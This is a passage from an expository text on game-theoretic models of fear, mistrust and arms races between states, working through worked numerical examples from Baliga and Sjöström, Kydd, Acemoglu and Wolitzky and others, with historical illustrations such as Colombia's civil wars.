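Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, describe how fear can compound without nervousness or faulty equipment. The argument starts from Hobbes's remark that even if "the wicked were fewer than the righteous", people can't tell them apart and so must suspect everyone (quoted in Baliga and Sjöström 2024, *Causes of War*).

In the 2004 model, two leaders decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. Building costs *c*, and a leader who builds alone gains *v*. A leader who doesn't build while the other does loses *d*. The cost *c* is the leader's type. It could be money, or political and moral reluctance, and only the leader knows it. Each leader's cost comes independently from the same distribution, where *F*(*c*) is the chance of a cost of *c* or less. If *p* is the chance that the other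 side builds, a leader builds when

*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*v* + *pd*.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, with *v* = 0.5 and *d* = 12. The 5% of leaders whose cost is below 0.5 are greedy in the sense used earlier and build whatever the other side does. Everyone else would prefer that nobody built. But all leaders know that the other side builds with a probability of at least 5%, and at *p* = 0.05 anyone with a cost below 1.08 does better by building. That is 11% of leaders. Everyone can work this out too, so the threshold rises again, and so on.

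| Step of reasoning | Builds if cost is below | Share that builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.74 | 17% |
| 4 | 2.50 | 25% |
| 5 | 3.37 | 34% |
| 6 | 4.38 | 44% |
| 7 | 5.53 | 55% |
| 8 | 6.86 | 69% |
| 9 | 8.39 | 84% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% |

No time passes between these steps, which all happen in the leaders' heads before anyone has built anything. A leader with a cost of 9 ends up building weapons despite strongly wanting to avoid an arms race and thinking that only one rival in twenty wants one. Both sides pay for weapons and neither gains an advantage.

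Each step adds 1.15 times as much as the one before, so the starting share hardly affects how far the contagion spreads. If *v* were 0.01, only one leader in a thousand would be greedy, and the contagion would still reach everybody, though it would take thirty steps instead of ten.

The contagion can stop early if few leaders are nearly greedy. Suppose the costs follow *F*(*c*) = (*c*/10)², which makes low costs rare. With the same *v* and *d*, the share of leaders who build rises only from 0.25% to 0.28%, because there are almost no leaders with costs just above those of the greedy types for the fear to spread to. The smaller number of greedy leaders is not the only reason. If *v* is raised to 2.5, about 6% of leaders are greedy, more than in the first example, but the contagion still stops at about 17%.

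Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is that *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*. A leader with cost *c* who expects every lower-cost type to build faces an expected loss of *F*(*c*)*d* from holding back. If that loss is always at least the cost of building, fear of the lower-cost types leads each type in turn to build. Their first theorem shows that everyone building is then the only equilibrium, however small *v* is, but that if the condition fails and *v* is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some leaders hold back.

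The proof of the first part is by contradiction. If some leaders did hold back, each side would have a borderline type that was indifferent between building and not building, with costs *c*₁ and *c*₂, where *c*₁ ≤ *c*₂. Indifference means *c*₁ = (1 − *F*(*c*₂))*v* + *F*(*c*₂)*d*. The right-hand side is greater than *F*(*c*₁)*d*, so *c*₁ violates the multiplier condition.

The theorem gives a condition under which restraint is impossible. Even when that condition fails, restraint isn't guaranteed, because everyone building remains an equilibrium. The leaders in the model all have the same estimate of the other side and differ only in how much they mind building, so the theorem doesn't describe an unusually frightened party. Whether leaders could avoid a buildup by talking first is a separate question, and the answer depends on who gains from being believed.

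### One suspicious side or two

Baliga and Sjöström remark that the arms race needs *mutual* distrust, and that no contagion can occur if everyone knows one side's type. Under the mistrust cutoff, however, one suspicious side is enough even when the other is known to be harmless. The apparent contradiction arises because the two results concern different amounts of fear.

Suppose everyone knows that the second leader's cost is 5. In the first example above, this leader builds only if the chance that the other side builds is more than 39%. Greedy types make up 5% of the first side, so the second leader can hold back. Knowing this, every non-greedy leader on the first side also holds back, and the chance that the first side builds is 5% instead of 100%. If greedy types made up half of the first side, the second leader would build at once, and so would everybody else.

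The 39% is the same mistrust cutoff, written as (*c* − *v*)/(*d* − *v*) in the payoffs of the arms game. A large fear on one side can therefore cause a conflict by itself, but a small one must pass back and forth between two sides that are unsure of each other. A small fear also causes conflict only if types vary gradually. If every state is either normal or bad, a normal state can tolerate a small chance of meeting a bad one.

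Fear of how bad an attack would be also works through this loop. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström let some leaders have building costs above *d*, the loss they fear from an attack. These leaders never build, which halts the spread. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and *v* = 0.5, 20% of leaders build when *d* is 8, a third when it is 9, half when it is 9.5, and all of them when it is 10. Raising the feared loss from 8 to 9 therefore has a much smaller effect than raising it from 9 to 10, which triples the share that builds.

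Acharya and Ramsay's model goes further by removing the bad types altogether. Two states are unsure whether military technology favours attack, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which would put them in a stag hunt. Each gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the technology. Cooperation fails even when a state's reading is high enough for it to be certain that they are in a stag hunt and that the other side is certain of this too.

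To see why, suppose that states cooperate only above some reading. A state exactly at that point thinks there is an even chance that the other side's reading is lower and that it will defect. If a state loses more by cooperating with a defector than by defecting on a cooperator, even odds aren't good enough, and this state defects. The same argument then applies to the next reading up, and so on. Taken literally, leaders would have to reason through a very long chain of beliefs about beliefs, but the argument is meant as a metaphor for their deep suspicions of each other. It answers Glaser's point that security seekers who recognise each other should be able to cooperate, though only where defection is the safer choice.

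### Fear of being surprised

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, use similar reasoning to ask when weapons keep the peace. In their model, two armed groups choose between peace and attack in each period until one of them attacks. Let *V* be what lasting peace is worth to a group, *X* what it gets from launching a surprise attack, *W* what it gets if both attack at once, and *S* what it gets if it suffers a surprise attack.

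If both groups know all the payoffs exactly, peace is possible whenever *V* is at least *X*, and what happens to the victim is irrelevant. If they have even slightly different readings of how valuable peace is, each has to allow for the other attacking. For equally strong groups, peace then lasts only if

*V* − *X* > *W* − *S*.

The left side is what a group would give up by attacking a peaceful opponent. The right side is what it would save by not being caught unprepared. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the two motives predatory and preemptive. More weapons usually weaken the first, because they make any war more painful, but they can strengthen the second. The numbers here are illustrative, with *V* = 10:

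| Weapons | *X* | *W* | *S* | *V* − *X* | *W* − *S* | Peace lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| Intermediate | 6 | 2 | −3 | 4 | 5 | no |
| Extremely destructive | −48 | −49 | −50 | 58 | 1 | yes |

The intermediate weapons make attacking less attractive, but peace still fails because being surprised is so much worse. With extremely destructive weapons, it hardly matters who strikes first. The authors suggest that this may be why nuclear weapons seem to have discouraged direct war between the superpowers, while semi-automatic rifles seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

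Schelling had made a related point, that large missile arsenals on both sides can be more stable than small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack in order to deter one, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to expect to leave fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. With large arsenals, neither side has to panic about falling a little behind. Schelling warned that the example was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races.

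When the groups differ in strength, Chassang and Padró i Miquel's condition becomes

(*V* − *X*₁)(*V* − *X*₂) > (*W*₁ − *S*₁)(*W*₂ − *S*₂),

where both terms on the left must be positive. The preemptive motives are multiplied together, so if either side has almost nothing to fear from surprise, the right-hand side is close to zero. This is quite different from the mistrust cutoff, under which the more fearful side decides. Here one secure side can be enough to keep the peace, since its rival knows that it has no reason to rush.

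Unequal strength can reduce the incentive to strike first, because a much stronger group wins whether or not it is surprised. But the weaker group must keep enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive. If C's alarm leads the alliance to outgun its neighbour, the result could be a calmer border or an invasion, depending on how many weapons the neighbour has left.

The same logic changes the case for peacekeepers who arrive late. When both sides know the payoffs exactly, promising to send them makes war more likely because it shortens the punishment for starting one. When both sides fear a surprise attack, the promise can make war less likely because it limits how much a victim could lose. It helps most in wars where the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse.

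### When fear holds states back

All of this assumes strategic complements. If the actions are strategic substitutes, expecting aggression makes a state less aggressive, so the feedback dampens itself. In a version of the arms game with costs spread evenly between 0 and 10, a lone builder gains 8 and an unarmed state that faces an armed one loses only 3. A leader now builds if *c* is below 8 − 5*p*. If nobody expected the other side to build, 80% would build. If they expected 80%, only 40% would, and if they expected 40%, 60% would. The share settles at about 53%, so fear of meeting an armed rival deters about a third of the leaders who would otherwise have built. Baliga and Sjöström describe this effect in *The Hobbesian Trap* when they say that uncertainty can promote peace "by keeping greed in check".

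As in the game of chicken, being more alarmed puts a leader at a disadvantage. A leader who became convinced that the chance of facing an armed rival was 90% would build only 35% of the time, and a rival who knew this would build about 62% of the time.

Fear of war can make war more likely. In one model in *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström let two states share a territory equally, and each can try to seize part of the other's half. An attempt that succeeds commits the state irrevocably. If only one side is committed, the other concedes as much territory as it would rather lose than fight over. If both are, there is war. States that fear war more concede more, so their rivals gain more by challenging them. Suppose an attempt succeeds four times in five and the cost of trying is equally likely to be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory. If war would cost each side a tenth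 of the territory's value, each tries about 8% of the time and the chance of war is about 0.4%. If war would cost three tenths, each tries about 20% of the time and the chance is about 2.6%. Baliga and Sjöström think this may help explain the many provocations of the Cold War, such as Khrushchev's support for the Cuban revolution in 1960.

A government may not know which of these situations it is in. *The Hobbesian Trap* includes a model of a small country that might be developing weapons of mass destruction and doesn't know whether the great power it faces is fearful or greedy. A fearful great power will attack if it thinks the country is probably armed, and a greedy one will attack if it thinks the country is probably unarmed. For example, the greedy type might attack if it thinks the chance of weapons is below 30%, and the fearful type if it thinks the chance is above 60%. The country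 is then safe from both if it refuses inspections and keeps the great power's estimate between 30% and 60%. If inspectors reveal whether it has weapons, one of the two types will attack.

This fits Saddam Hussein, who had such weapons in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and didn't reveal the truth either time. It also means that openness, the usual way to reassure a frightened rival, can be dangerous when the rival might be greedy instead. Ambiguity works only if the fearful type is fairly tolerant of the risk. If the fearful type would attack at a 20% or higher chance of weapons, and the greedy type at anything under 30%, no level of doubt is safe, and the small country has to choose which type to risk an attack from.

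## Fear and suspicion over repeated encounters

Models of a single encounter can explain why frightened states arm, but the fourth link in the claim about alarm is that outcomes get worse as the rounds repeat. This requires something to carry over from one round to the next. Weapons carry over, as in Richardson's equations, and so does suspicion. Each time a rival arms or holds back, a state learns something about the type of rival it faces, or thinks it does.

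### What a build-up reveals

Suppose the neighbour adds a second missile brigade to the one already on the border. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that suspicion should grow even if nobody is biased. People who study conflict spirals have often blamed psychological bias for this suspicion.

In Kydd's model, each of two states is either a security seeker or greedy. Each gets an intelligence report about the other, which is sometimes wrong, and neither can see the other's report. A security seeker may therefore be trusting or fearful, and its rival doesn't know which. In one equilibrium, trusting security seekers don't build weapons, but fearful ones and greedy states do.

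Suppose, for illustration, that one state in five is greedy and one report in five is wrong. A security seeker puts the chance that its neighbour is greedy at 6% after a reassuring report and 50% after an alarming one. Then the neighbour builds. A greedy neighbour was certain to do this, but a security-seeking one builds only if it got a false report, which happens one time in five. The odds of greed therefore rise fivefold, which takes the trusting state's estimate from 6% to 24% and the fearful state's from 50% to 83%. Both states have reasoned correctly. If the neighbour hadn't built, both would have known that it was a security seeker.

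A build-up is weaker evidence of greed when fear is common. If three in five security seekers were fearful, arming would raise the odds that a state is greedy by only two thirds, and the fearful state's estimate would go from 50% to about 63%. So arming out of fear does less harm to a state's reputation when others already know it is frightened. But a greedy state can then pass more easily as a frightened one.

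States can also show that they mean no harm by not building up their arms. Kydd found that weak states, and states that stand to lose much from arms races and war, are especially likely to do this.

In a 2005 book quoted by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Kydd expected "tragic" spirals, in which fear drives two security seekers into conflict, to be a small proportion of conflicts, especially as information improves. The numbers above show why, if we suppose that conflict breaks out whenever both sides build. A greedy state and a security seeker then fight if the security seeker's report is right, which it usually is. Two security seekers fight only if both reports are wrong, which happens one time in 25. Across all pairs of states, about 8% of conflicts are between two security seekers. If only one report in twenty were wrong, the figure would be under 0.5%. On this view, somebody's alarm was justified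 in nearly every conflict, but the calculation covers only one round.

### When a peaceful move looks hostile

Acemoglu and Wolitzky repeat the encounter between a first mover and a responder infinitely many times, with the two sides taking turns moving first. A hostile move always looks hostile, and a peaceful one looks hostile with probability π, the misperception rate. A move that looks peaceful still proves that the side making it is normal. Types never change, and each side cares only about its payoff in the current period.

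A normal first mover holds back if its mistrust is below

1 − *l* / [(1 − π)(1 + *l*)],

where *l* is again the loss from being struck while holding back. Take *l* = 4, a gain from striking first of *g* = 0.6, a misperception rate of 10% and initial mistrust of 5% on both sides, which is State A's estimate of the neighbour. The limit is then 11%, so the first mover holds back. If the other side misreads this, its mistrust jumps to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 34%. That is well over the limit, so it acts aggressively when its own turn comes to move first.

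What happens next depends on whether the first side knows about the mistake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal sides eventually settle into peace if misperceptions are public. The first side expects the other's aggression, because any normal rival with the same false impression would act the same way. Its mistrust therefore stays at 5%, and it holds back again at its next turn. The other side learns the truth once it reads one such move correctly, and the chance of misreading three in a row is one in a thousand.

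Governments seldom know how others have interpreted their actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this uncertainty about what the other side has seen "misunderstanding", and give Taiwan as an example. At a security conference in 2022, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that American policy on Taiwan was unchanged but China's was not. China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, denied that the mainland was changing the status quo, and blamed Taiwanese separatists and outside forces.

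When misperceptions are private, one early mistake can cause permanent conflict. In the example, suppose the second side misreads the first move and acts aggressively in period 2. The first side knows that it may be facing a bad type, but also that the other side may have misread its opening move, or that it may be misreading a peaceful move now. The chance of at least one of these two mistakes is 19%, so its mistrust rises from 5% to about 22%. That is also over the limit, so it acts aggressively in period 3, and neither side ever holds back again. Two states that both want peace and reason correctly therefore have a one-in-ten chance of permanent conflict.

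If the first mistake comes in a later period, it does less damage. By then, at least one side has seen a peaceful move and knows that its rival is normal, so it keeps holding back until the rival notices. In this example, the other nine in ten pairs end up at peace.

In this model, mistrust rises to about a third on both sides and stays there, and the conflict is permanent. The fourth link of the claim is therefore only partly right, because repetition can make the damage last, but later rounds are no worse than earlier ones.

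### Short memories and recurring conflict

Acemoglu and Wolitzky get a different result when they shorten the players' memories. Each side is a series of generations, and each generation knows the date but has seen only the other side's latest move. If that move looked hostile, that generation can't tell when the trouble began or who started it. Richard English, a historian who has written about the Irish Republican Army, described a similar confusion: "We all have different starting points for evil."

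A hostile signal in period 1 means either that the other group is bad or that a mistake has just happened. By period 6, there have been six chances for a mistake, any of which could have started a conflict that is still going on. A hostile signal then is therefore weaker evidence that the other group is bad.

| Period of the hostile signal | Chance of a mistake by then | Mistrust after the signal |
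|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 19% | 22% |
| 3 | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 34% | 13% |
| 5 | 41% | 11.4% |
| 6 | 47% | 10.1% |

After six periods, mistrust is back below the 11.1% limit. The generation that moves first in period 7 therefore refrains from aggression regardless of what it has seen, and trust restarts every sixth period after that. Between two normal sides, 47% of these cycles include a conflict, and the sides spend about 30% of their time in conflict. Forgetting helps them because a generation that doesn't know how a conflict began has to allow that it may have begun by accident.

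Better information does surprisingly little to reduce this. When mistakes are rare, hostility is strong evidence of a bad type, and it takes a long time before there have been enough chances for a mistake to explain it. Conflicts become rarer but last longer. In the table, the other numbers in the example stay fixed, and a conflict lasts from the misread move until trust restarts.

| Misperception rate | Trust restarts every | Average length of a conflict | Time two normal sides spend in conflict |
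|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 periods | 4 periods | 30% |
| 1% | 25 periods | 14 periods | 12% |
| 0.1% | 238 periods | 124 periods | 11% |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute Kydd's view of tragic spirals. If 5% of groups are bad and mistakes happen once in a thousand moves, only about 1% of the conflicts in a single encounter are between two normal sides. When encounters repeat and memories are short, two normal sides account for about half of all the time spent in conflict. Kydd's conclusion seems right for one encounter but doesn't carry over to a long rivalry of this kind. It isn't clear which kind of model suits states better. States have archives and historians, but their citizens and leaders often disagree about how a conflict began.

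Reducing mistrust lowers conflict much more than reducing misperception does. At a misperception rate of 1%, cutting initial mistrust from 5% to 1% shortens the cycle from 25 periods to 5 and reduces the time in conflict from 12% to 3%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2012), in *Cycles of Distrust*, prove that conflict between normal groups disappears if mistrust and misperception both shrink towards zero, but not if only misperception does.

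Higher mistrust has the opposite effect. With misperception back at 10%, raising initial mistrust on both sides from 5% to 8% doubles the cycle to 12 periods and raises the share of time spent in conflict to 46%. At 10% mistrust, the cycle lasts 21 periods and the share is 62%. Above the 11% limit, neither side ever makes a peaceful move, so there would be no peace if both sides started out as mistrustful as State B, at 20%.

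The highest-alarm rule can also do harm by making an alliance misread peaceful moves more often. If each of the three allies again errs one time in ten, and one mistaken ally is enough to trigger a hostile response, the alliance misreads 27% of them. For a neighbour that moves first, holding back is then worth 0.73 − 0.27 × 4, or about −0.36, even if it trusts the alliance completely. Acting aggressively is worth 0, so the neighbour never makes a peaceful move. Majority voting cuts the misreadings to about 3%, and the neighbour would then hold back as long as its mistrust was no more than 18%.

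This extension of the example makes majority voting look better than it should, because in the model nobody overlooks a real attack. It still suggests that the rule can discourage a rival from showing restraint even before any ally becomes more afraid.

### Colombia's civil wars

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main illustration of a conflict cycle is Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties and their supporters began fighting civil wars in 1851. More followed in 1854, 1859, 1876, 1884, 1895 and 1899. The last war ended in 1902, and the next four decades were more peaceful.

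In the 1940s, Colombia's Conservatives began to fear that the Liberals were becoming popular enough to shut them out of power permanently. The murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948 set off mob violence in Bogotá, which the Conservatives took for a Liberal move against them. Their reaction escalated the conflict into the long civil war that Colombians call La Violencia. The conflict didn't become permanent, because the parties signed a power-sharing agreement in 1957. Acemoglu and Wolitzky don't think the agreement came from a softening on either side, because hardliners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez arranged it.

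The Conservatives' reading of the Bogotá riots fits the model well. Their earlier fear of losing power permanently fits less well, because a party can face that danger even when neither side misreads the other. The 1957 agreement also has another possible explanation, which is that sharing power reduced the danger the Conservatives had feared. In the model, peace returns without any change in what the two sides stand to lose.

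The gaps between the starts of the nineteenth-century wars ranged from three to seventeen years, while the model's conflicts end on a fixed schedule. Acemoglu and Wolitzky get irregular cycles if nobody knows the date. A generation that sees hostility then interprets it based on how common conflict is in the long run, and sometimes tries peace. With the numbers used above, such a generation tries peace about 15% of the time, and two normal sides are in conflict about 42% of the time.

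### The learning trap

Conflict becomes permanent in these models because it stops producing information. A state can learn from its rival's behaviour only if normal and bad rivals behave differently. Suppose the alliance follows C's judgement and arms every year, whatever the neighbour does. A bad neighbour arms, and so does a normal one, because it faces an armed alliance. C sees an armed neighbour every year, as it predicted. But since either type would have armed, the chance that the neighbour is bad stays at 60%. Officials who count each year as further proof that they were right are mistaken.

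If the alliance held back once, it could get evidence about the neighbour's intentions. Suppose a normal neighbour would respond peacefully 90% of the time and a bad one never would. C would then expect a peaceful response with 36% probability, and that response would prove the neighbour is normal. A hostile response would raise C's estimate that the neighbour is bad to 94%. A policy of always arming gives up this evidence, so nothing that happens under the policy can count against it. The neighbour might still end this pattern by making a peaceful move of its own, as long as the allies notice it and don't explain it away.

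Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this to "learning traps" in economic models of experimentation. For example, a shopkeeper who drops a product after one bad week never finds out whether that week was typical.

The economists Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti built a related model of a "war trap", in which one side doesn't know whether the other is normal or bad, and peace and war can be mistaken for each other. Once the uninformed side is suspicious enough, both normal and bad opponents fight. The uninformed side then learns nothing about its opponent from war, so its suspicion stops changing. It can therefore never become certain that its opponent is bad, but it may stay suspicious enough to fight a normal one forever. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, the model ends in permanent war or permanent peace instead of cycles because its players don't forget.

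How hard it is to leave a trap depends on how much a state cares about the future. In the example with private misperceptions, each side comes to believe there is about a one-in-three chance that its rival is bad. The side that then makes the first peaceful move loses about 1 on average, the value of one period of mutual peace, and has a 59% chance of convincing the other side. Two periods of peace would make up for that loss. The trap holds because Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume, to keep the analysis simple, that nobody looks even two periods ahead. Most governments probably look further. For a state like C, which doubts it would survive if its peaceful move were not returned, the test could be too dangerous however patient it is.

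Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, studies a repeated version of Baliga and Sjöström's arms game between states that value the future. A state that arms may gain for a while, but it may also set off an arms race that neither side wants. The fear of starting a race therefore counteracts the fear of falling behind in one. In the equilibrium, each state's restraint depends on its rival's, and even some aggressive states hold back. Balsgaard thinks this helps explain why far fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Second World War than people predicted.

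In this model, a larger share of pacifist states makes cooperation less likely, because aggressive states then have less retaliation to fear. But retaliation is also dangerous, because a state that mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one might retaliate against a rival that had done nothing hostile.

### Concessions that reveal type

To end a rival's fear, a state has to do something that a greedy state wouldn't. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that this is possible when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

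Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, model repeated encounters with simple payoffs. A security seeker gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it alone defects, 0 if both defect and −1 if it alone cooperates. A greedy state's payoffs differ only in that it gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from defecting alone. The two sides play twice, and the stakes in the first round are α times those in the second. Each side's trust, *t*, is the probability it assigns to the other being a security seeker. In a single round, a security seeker cooperates only if *t* is at least one half.

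With two rounds, it can make sense to cooperate at much lower levels of trust. Suppose that security seekers cooperate in the first round and greedy states defect, so that the first round reveals each side's type. Cooperating in that round then earns the other side's confidence, which is worth 2*t* on average in the second round to either type. The cost differs between them. A greedy state that cooperates gives up α on average, and a security seeker gives up only α(1 − 2*t*). The concession therefore separates the types when

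2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

If α is too low, greedy states also make the concession, and if it is too high, security seekers don't dare make it. Some value of α always avoids both problems, so Kydd concluded in 2005 that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

| Trust | Smallest first stake that works | Largest first stake that works |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
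| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

C, with 40% trust, has a wide choice of concessions. At 5% trust, the first stake has to be between 10% and 11% of the second, and no government could measure the value of a concession that precisely. Reassurance is always possible in the model, but the table suggests that the more frightened the two sides are, the easier it is to choose a concession outside the range that works.

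Yoder and Haynes report that offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, call reassurance through concessions a "Goldilocks problem" and doubt that the right conditions for it often arise. Kydd had accepted part of this point in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, noting that a concession with no military value would be cheap talk, meaning a message that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. To work, a concession must be risky, and the frightened state must be willing to take the risk.

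Leaders can also make their gestures harder to misread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Nelson Mandela at the 1995 Rugby World Cup, in the uncertain period after white rule ended in South Africa. He wore the jersey of the national team, which people had associated with apartheid, and handed the trophy to its Afrikaner captain.

International organisations may help by letting governments find out when others have misread them. In the model, this would turn private misperceptions into public ones, which normal states can recover from. A mediator who only wants peace may help less, because it will always advise against fighting and so its advice conveys no information. In some models, a mediator who leans towards one side can be more useful.

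### Costly reassurance and leaks

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) adds communication to a short-memory model like Acemoglu and Wolitzky's. Before the two sides act, one can pay to send the other a private reassurance. A free message would be useless, because bad types also want the other side to relax.

The cost of the message again has to be in a middle range. Suppose *l* = 4, *g* = 0.6, and the sender has 34% mistrust after an alarming experience. If the message costs more than about 0.66 of the value of one period of peace, it isn't worth sending. If it costs less than about 0.36, the sender does best to send it and then attack. Between these limits, the sender sends the message and holds back, and a normal receiver also holds back more than 90% of the time. If the sender's mistrust is 60%, the useful range shrinks to between 0.22 and 0.40.

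Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that private reassurance makes conflict less likely to start but does not affect how long it lasts. The first result holds only in the upper part of the cost range, where the sender then holds back. They also conclude that normal states send reassurance only after an alarming experience, but an inequality in their proof is reversed. A state with a good experience is more confident that the other side is normal and open to persuasion, so it has more to gain from the message.

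Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's argument about leaks doesn't depend on that step. If a reassurance becomes public and peace follows, everybody learns that both sides are normal, and the peace can last for good. If conflict follows instead, later generations may expect every overture to fail. Anyone who expects the other side to fight is then worse off holding back, so the expectation sustains itself even between two normal sides. They therefore recommend private channels unless the public is likely to rally behind a single success. They suggest testing the idea by examining how conflicts developed after overtures leaked.

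## Who gains from alarm

The claim that rewarding alarm worsens security competition assumes that the most frightened actor gets something calmer actors don't. Otherwise, nobody would have a reason to copy it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government loses 3 by pulling its missiles back from a border. If the neighbour asking for this is sincerely afraid, the concession averts a loss of 5, because a frightened neighbour might otherwise attack. If the neighbour is pretending, it averts nothing. Conceding is worthwhile on average only if more than 60% of such claims are sincere.

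Suppose the government deals with 30 states that are sincerely afraid and 40 greedy ones that want the same concession. While only the frightened states ask, each concession brings the government a net gain of 2. Once 20 greedy states also ask, only 60% of claims are sincere and the average gain falls to zero. If all 40 ask, the government loses about 0.9 per concession on average. Under the highest-alarm rule, it would keep conceding. A government that weighed these gains and losses would stop, and the 30 frightened states would then get nothing either.

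Lying may carry a small penalty. If the penalty for a false claim is 0.3 and the concession is worth 3 to a greedy state, then in equilibrium half of the greedy states ask and the government grants one claim in ten. So a government that adjusts to imitation limits what anyone can gain from alarm.

The government can also ask for proof that its neighbour is frightened rather than greedy, by moving its missiles only if the neighbour pulls its own tanks back from the same border. If a frightened state would lose 1 by doing this and a greedy state would lose 4, because it had plans for the tanks, then only the frightened state will accept in return for a concession worth 3. Pulling back the tanks is a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's type because other types would lose too much by imitating it. Kydd's reassurance game works in the same way. The test fails if the concession is worth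 5 to a greedy state, which will then accept. It also fails if a state is so frightened that it would lose more than 3 by moving its tanks, because it will refuse and look greedy.

Refusing a sincere claim can be very dangerous. If refusal raised the chance of a war with losses of 100 by 20 percentage points, conceding to a sincere claim would avert an expected loss of 20, and concessions would be worthwhile as long as more than 15% of claims were sincere. But only states that could start such a war benefit from this argument. A terrified state that cannot attack anyone has much less bargaining power.

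### Appeasement

In some models, appeasing a threatening state is a reasonable policy, despite its bad reputation since Munich. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, starts from Britain's position in the 1930s, in which a declining state doesn't know whether a rising one has limited or unlimited aims. The declining state would rather concede than fight if those aims are limited, but if they are unlimited, it would rather fight early, before it gets weaker.

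Suppose the declining state holds something worth 100 and would lose 20 by fighting a war, whether or not it won. It has a 60% chance of winning now and a 50% chance next year, so fighting now is worth 40 and fighting next year is worth 30. A concession of 15 would satisfy a rival with limited aims and leave the state with 85. Conceding first is better than fighting at once if there is more than about an 18% chance that the rival's aims are limited. If the chance of winning next year were only 30%, that threshold would be 40%. In Powell's equilibrium, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

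The usual objection to appeasement is that giving way to one challenger encourages others who are watching. Economists formalised this with a model of a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. If the competitors aren't sure whether the store prefers price wars, even a store that would rather avoid them may fight the first competitor to deter the rest.

*Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) adds that fighting uses up resources. Suppose a state has 10 units of strength and needs 6 to deter a second challenger. If fighting the first uses up 5, the state proves its resolve but is left too weak to deter the second. In Treisman's model, fighting the first challenger is self-defeating when the stakes are either high or low, or, if the state can choose the stakes, when fighting uses up a lot of resources. If even resolute states would concede, a concession doesn't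 show that a state is weak. Treisman contrasts the British Empire, which apparently slowed its decline by conceding selectively, with Spain under Philip IV, which hastened its decline by fighting for its reputation. The two cases illustrate the argument but do little to test it.

Treisman's argument applies even if the challenger can't be satisfied, provided it doesn't try to destroy the state in one go. But the argument doesn't show that concessions are harmless. In the same model, the state does best to demand less in advance from challengers that would lose little by fighting. This rewards those challengers, so a state that could pass as one would want to. The reward is for readiness to fight, though, whether or not that readiness comes from fear.

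### Treating a rival as paranoid

A government could instead dismiss an extreme fear as a kind of illness. The philosopher Narveson (1985), in *Getting on the Road to Peace*, considered this response in the case of a civilian airliner that Soviet pilots shot down in 1983 after it strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet officials insisted the plane had been spying. Narveson did not find this credible, since American satellites already passed over the area routinely, and he was tempted to call the Soviet leadership paranoid.

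Narveson rejected the word for two reasons. It is an insult, which doesn't help keep the peace. It also implies that a rival needs treatment instead of reasoning, and patronising an armed rival is dangerous. Narveson wanted each side to presume the other rational and not malevolent until there is good evidence otherwise.

Planning for the worst case breaks that presumption. If I hide the cutlery whenever my old friend Bill visits, in case he is a murderer, Bill will reasonably begin to worry about me. Narveson thought NATO had behaved rather like this towards the Soviet Union, and that worst-case reasoning "can help to bring the worst case about".

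Narveson's remedy was for one side to keep an offensive force visibly smaller than its rival's, using the rival's own measures unless they were outrageous. Purely defensive weapons, such as antitank missiles, wouldn't count. A rival motivated only by fear could then safely cut its own forces, and one that didn't would have to explain why. If both sides adopted the policy, each would keep cutting its offensive forces to stay below the other.

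The main question is whether the smaller force is safe, and Narveson admitted that this was the more disputable assumption. It is plausible for nuclear weapons, since a state doesn't need to match its rival's arsenal to retaliate, but less plausible for tanks. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued that the Soviet army could concentrate on a few stretches of a 600-kilometre front while NATO had to defend all of it. Narveson replied that this would take months of preparation in full view of satellites. In Jackson and Morelli's model, lightly armed countries do sometimes get attacked, so the proposal depends heavily on the facts about particular weapons.

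Narveson also thought that one-sided mistrust would fade. If Jones buys a revolver out of fear of Smith, and Smith is sure that Jones won't use it, Smith won't buy one, and Jones will eventually leave the revolver at home. That seems right for mild fears, but the argument fails once Jones is frightened enough to shoot first, because Smith is then wrong to be sure that he won't.

### Who admits to being a hawk

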